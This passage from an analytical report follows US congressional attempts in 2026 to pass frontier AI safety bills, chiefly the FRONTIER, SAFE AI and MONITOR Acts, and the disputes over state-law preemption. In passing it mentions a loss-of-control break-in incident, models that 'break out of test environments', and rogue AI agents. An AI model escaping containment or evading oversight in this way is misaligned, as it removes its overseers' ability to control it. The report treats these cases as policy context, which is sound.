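On 23 July the sponsors replaced the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish risk-management plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and advocates with improving the earlier text, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan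 FRONTIER Act*. Their technical advice had changed the bill, but the new version kept preemption, and by October many Democrats considered it a nonstarter.

### The autumn talks stall

After the Hugging Face attack, 20 representatives asked Speaker Johnson for open hearings. A staffer told Irwin that such requests had vanished "into the August recess void". In early September, the Senate had about eight working weeks left in the year and the House had six, only one before the election. Members also had to deal with a budget bill and the war with Iran.

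The prospects for a safety bill briefly improved after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 10 September Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

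Advocates who wanted a strong law were wary of this bargain. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. They welcomed AI companies' recent voluntary commitments to be more open about their frontier models, but pointed out that such agreements cover only what the companies agree to.

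The talks had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported Cruz saying that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so his committee could not take it up before the election. He said he was "frustrated by that". Ten days later, Hashim and Irwin described the Thune and Klobuchar bill as a long way from a deal.

Preemption was a large part of the problem. In October, Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January, published her own framework, which did not mention preemption. Adam Thierer, a critic of state AI laws, replied that there could be no compromise until she got "serious about preemption".

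Control over legislation also mattered. Hashim and Irwin report that Democratic leaders particularly resented Trahan for going over their heads. The sponsors of a later bill had to promise they were working with the "committees of jurisdiction". An expert can persuade a bill's sponsor and still face a committee chair who would have preferred to write the bill.

The companies' leaders had publicly asked for legislation in September, but they also tried to influence what it would say. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. When a company says it "supports regulation," staffers can ask which bill it means.

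### A caucus and three bills

Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November, with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to help refine and promote bills, and to arrange for developers, independent experts and officials to brief members quickly after an incident. These briefings could give members more than the company's account of an incident. But a caucus cannot approve bills, and seven Republicans are about 3 percent of their party in the House.

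Hashim and colleagues describe the three main bills on frontier AI that existed by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast AI capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
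| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Requires approval before release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version without its Republican co-leader |

Targeted News Service dates the SAFE AI draft to 2 December, and its copy of Schiff's press release dates the MONITOR Act to 3 December. All three would have to start again in the new Congress in January.

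FRONTIER illustrates the trade-off over preemption. The July version had a Republican co-leader, Obernolte, but included preemption that Democrats would not accept. Trahan's revision drops the preemption and no longer lists Obernolte, though he and Trahan are still talking. A clearer briefing on AI risk would not resolve this trade-off.

SAFE AI kept the support of one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who said the bill would leave room for her state's own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill could allow CAISI to prohibit fully automated AI research, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models could by then handle tasks 32 times as long as they could at passage.

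A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 23 September 2026).

The White House again moved faster than lawmakers. In October it announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The bills that would legally require independent checks were then only weeks or months old.

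### The cases compared

| Case | Framing | Evidence | Messenger | Request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and forums, 2023 | Many, from jobs to extinction | Early chatbots, forecasts | Company leaders, scientists | Licensing, among others | A funding roadmap and no frontier AI law |
| Biology demonstration, April 2023 | Bioterrorism | Test tubes and a chatbot's recipe | Biosecurity experts | DNA screening | Included in Biden's order, later revoked |
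| Mythos, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | Anthropic's own tests | Anthropic, then 35 House members | Early access, a government plan | Trump's June order |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | National security | Officials' security fears | Executive branch officials | Keep foreigners from using it | Models withdrawn for 19 days |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Self-improving AI | Insiders' judgement | Over 1,300 AI company employees | An international effort to pace development | A House bill to monitor AI self-improvement |
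| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Loss of control | A real break-in | The companies, outside investigators | Hearings, an investigation | A Senate inquiry and a "kill switch" bill |
| Insiders' warnings, September 2026 | Extinction | Beliefs of company staff | Coxon and his colleagues | A pause | Stalled Senate talks, then stronger bills |

The size of the audience does not predict whether the federal government will act. Congress passed no legislation after Coxon's post went viral, but the government removed two AI models from the market in June without a comparable public campaign. Security framings led to executive action more often than other framings did, but this may be because officials responsible for security had the most useful legal powers.

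Requests also became more modest when they were turned into bills. In the best-documented case linking a message to a bill, the employees' statement called on the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The bill that the Office of Congressman Whitesides presents as a direct response is much more modest and would have CAISI track the trend.

### What caused what?

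Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of framing, evidence and messenger, especially because all three changed together. The cybersecurity cases had test results and involved companies that agencies already dealt with, while the extinction case relied on insiders' beliefs and came eight weeks before an election.

The cases also overlap. The announcement of Mythos, the order and the action against Fable 5 came within ten weeks of one another, so the later steps may have depended on the earlier ones. The December bills followed the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the Democrats' victory in the midterms. They also followed *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), which describes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models.

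Sponsors do explain their reasons. Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments", and Beyer cited both recent incidents and experts' warnings. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote in September that rogue AI agents were "science fiction come to life". He also said that he had heard about the existential threat for years, so the warning alone had not led him to introduce this bill. But sponsors have an incentive to mention whatever is in the news, even if they began drafting earlier.

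Rivalry between the parties is another possible explanation. According to Hashim and Irwin, Democrats published alternatives partly because they feared Republicans would push through their own bill after the election. Beyer and Jacobs were already discussing their bill at a conference around the start of October. The election may therefore have affected the number and timing of the bills as much as any incident did.

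Drafts and emails could help show whether briefings influenced policy. A provision that first appeared in a draft the week after a briefing, in the briefer's words, would be good evidence of influence. Researchers should also study periods when AI risk got little attention, because a table of well-known peaks in attention leaves out any action the government took at other times.

### Choosing not to legislate

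A member of Congress can understand a claim about AI risk and still oppose the bill, so the absence of a law does not show that Congress has failed to understand the danger, though advocates often treat it as a sign of this.

Some members of Congress and outside groups think federal restrictions on AI models would be worse than the risks they address. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government able to hold up a model, and so a company's revenue, could demand concessions, including limits on speech. This is a serious objection to the secret system of 2026. It would also apply to a published system, though clear criteria and a right of appeal should make abuse harder. RANE warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors. The administration makes a similar argument about competitiveness, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan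 AI kill switch bill*, from Congressman Lieu's office.

Others reject a bill because they take the risk seriously. Bullock and the ARI coalition both wanted federal rules, but not if it meant losing stronger state ones. Hashim feared that a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act. When Democrats refused to support the July version of FRONTIER, they may have correctly judged, by their own values, that having no federal law was better than passing that one.

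There is also a case for waiting, because legislators in 2023 would have had chatbots in mind and might have written rules that fit badly with the hundreds of cooperating agents of 2026. But a simple duty to report serious incidents would probably have remained useful. Waiting is also risky if the danger is close, which is why Senator Brian Schatz told his colleagues in November that it was "absolutely indefensible" to leave the subject until next year.

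It is hard to tell a considered refusal from neglect, but the record provides some evidence. In the 99–1 vote of 2025, senators considered and rejected a specific proposal. In the autumn of 2026, the Senate safety bill did not get a vote, and the negotiators said they still wanted a bill. Members were making a policy choice when they disagreed over preemption, but not when a hearing request got lost in the August recess.
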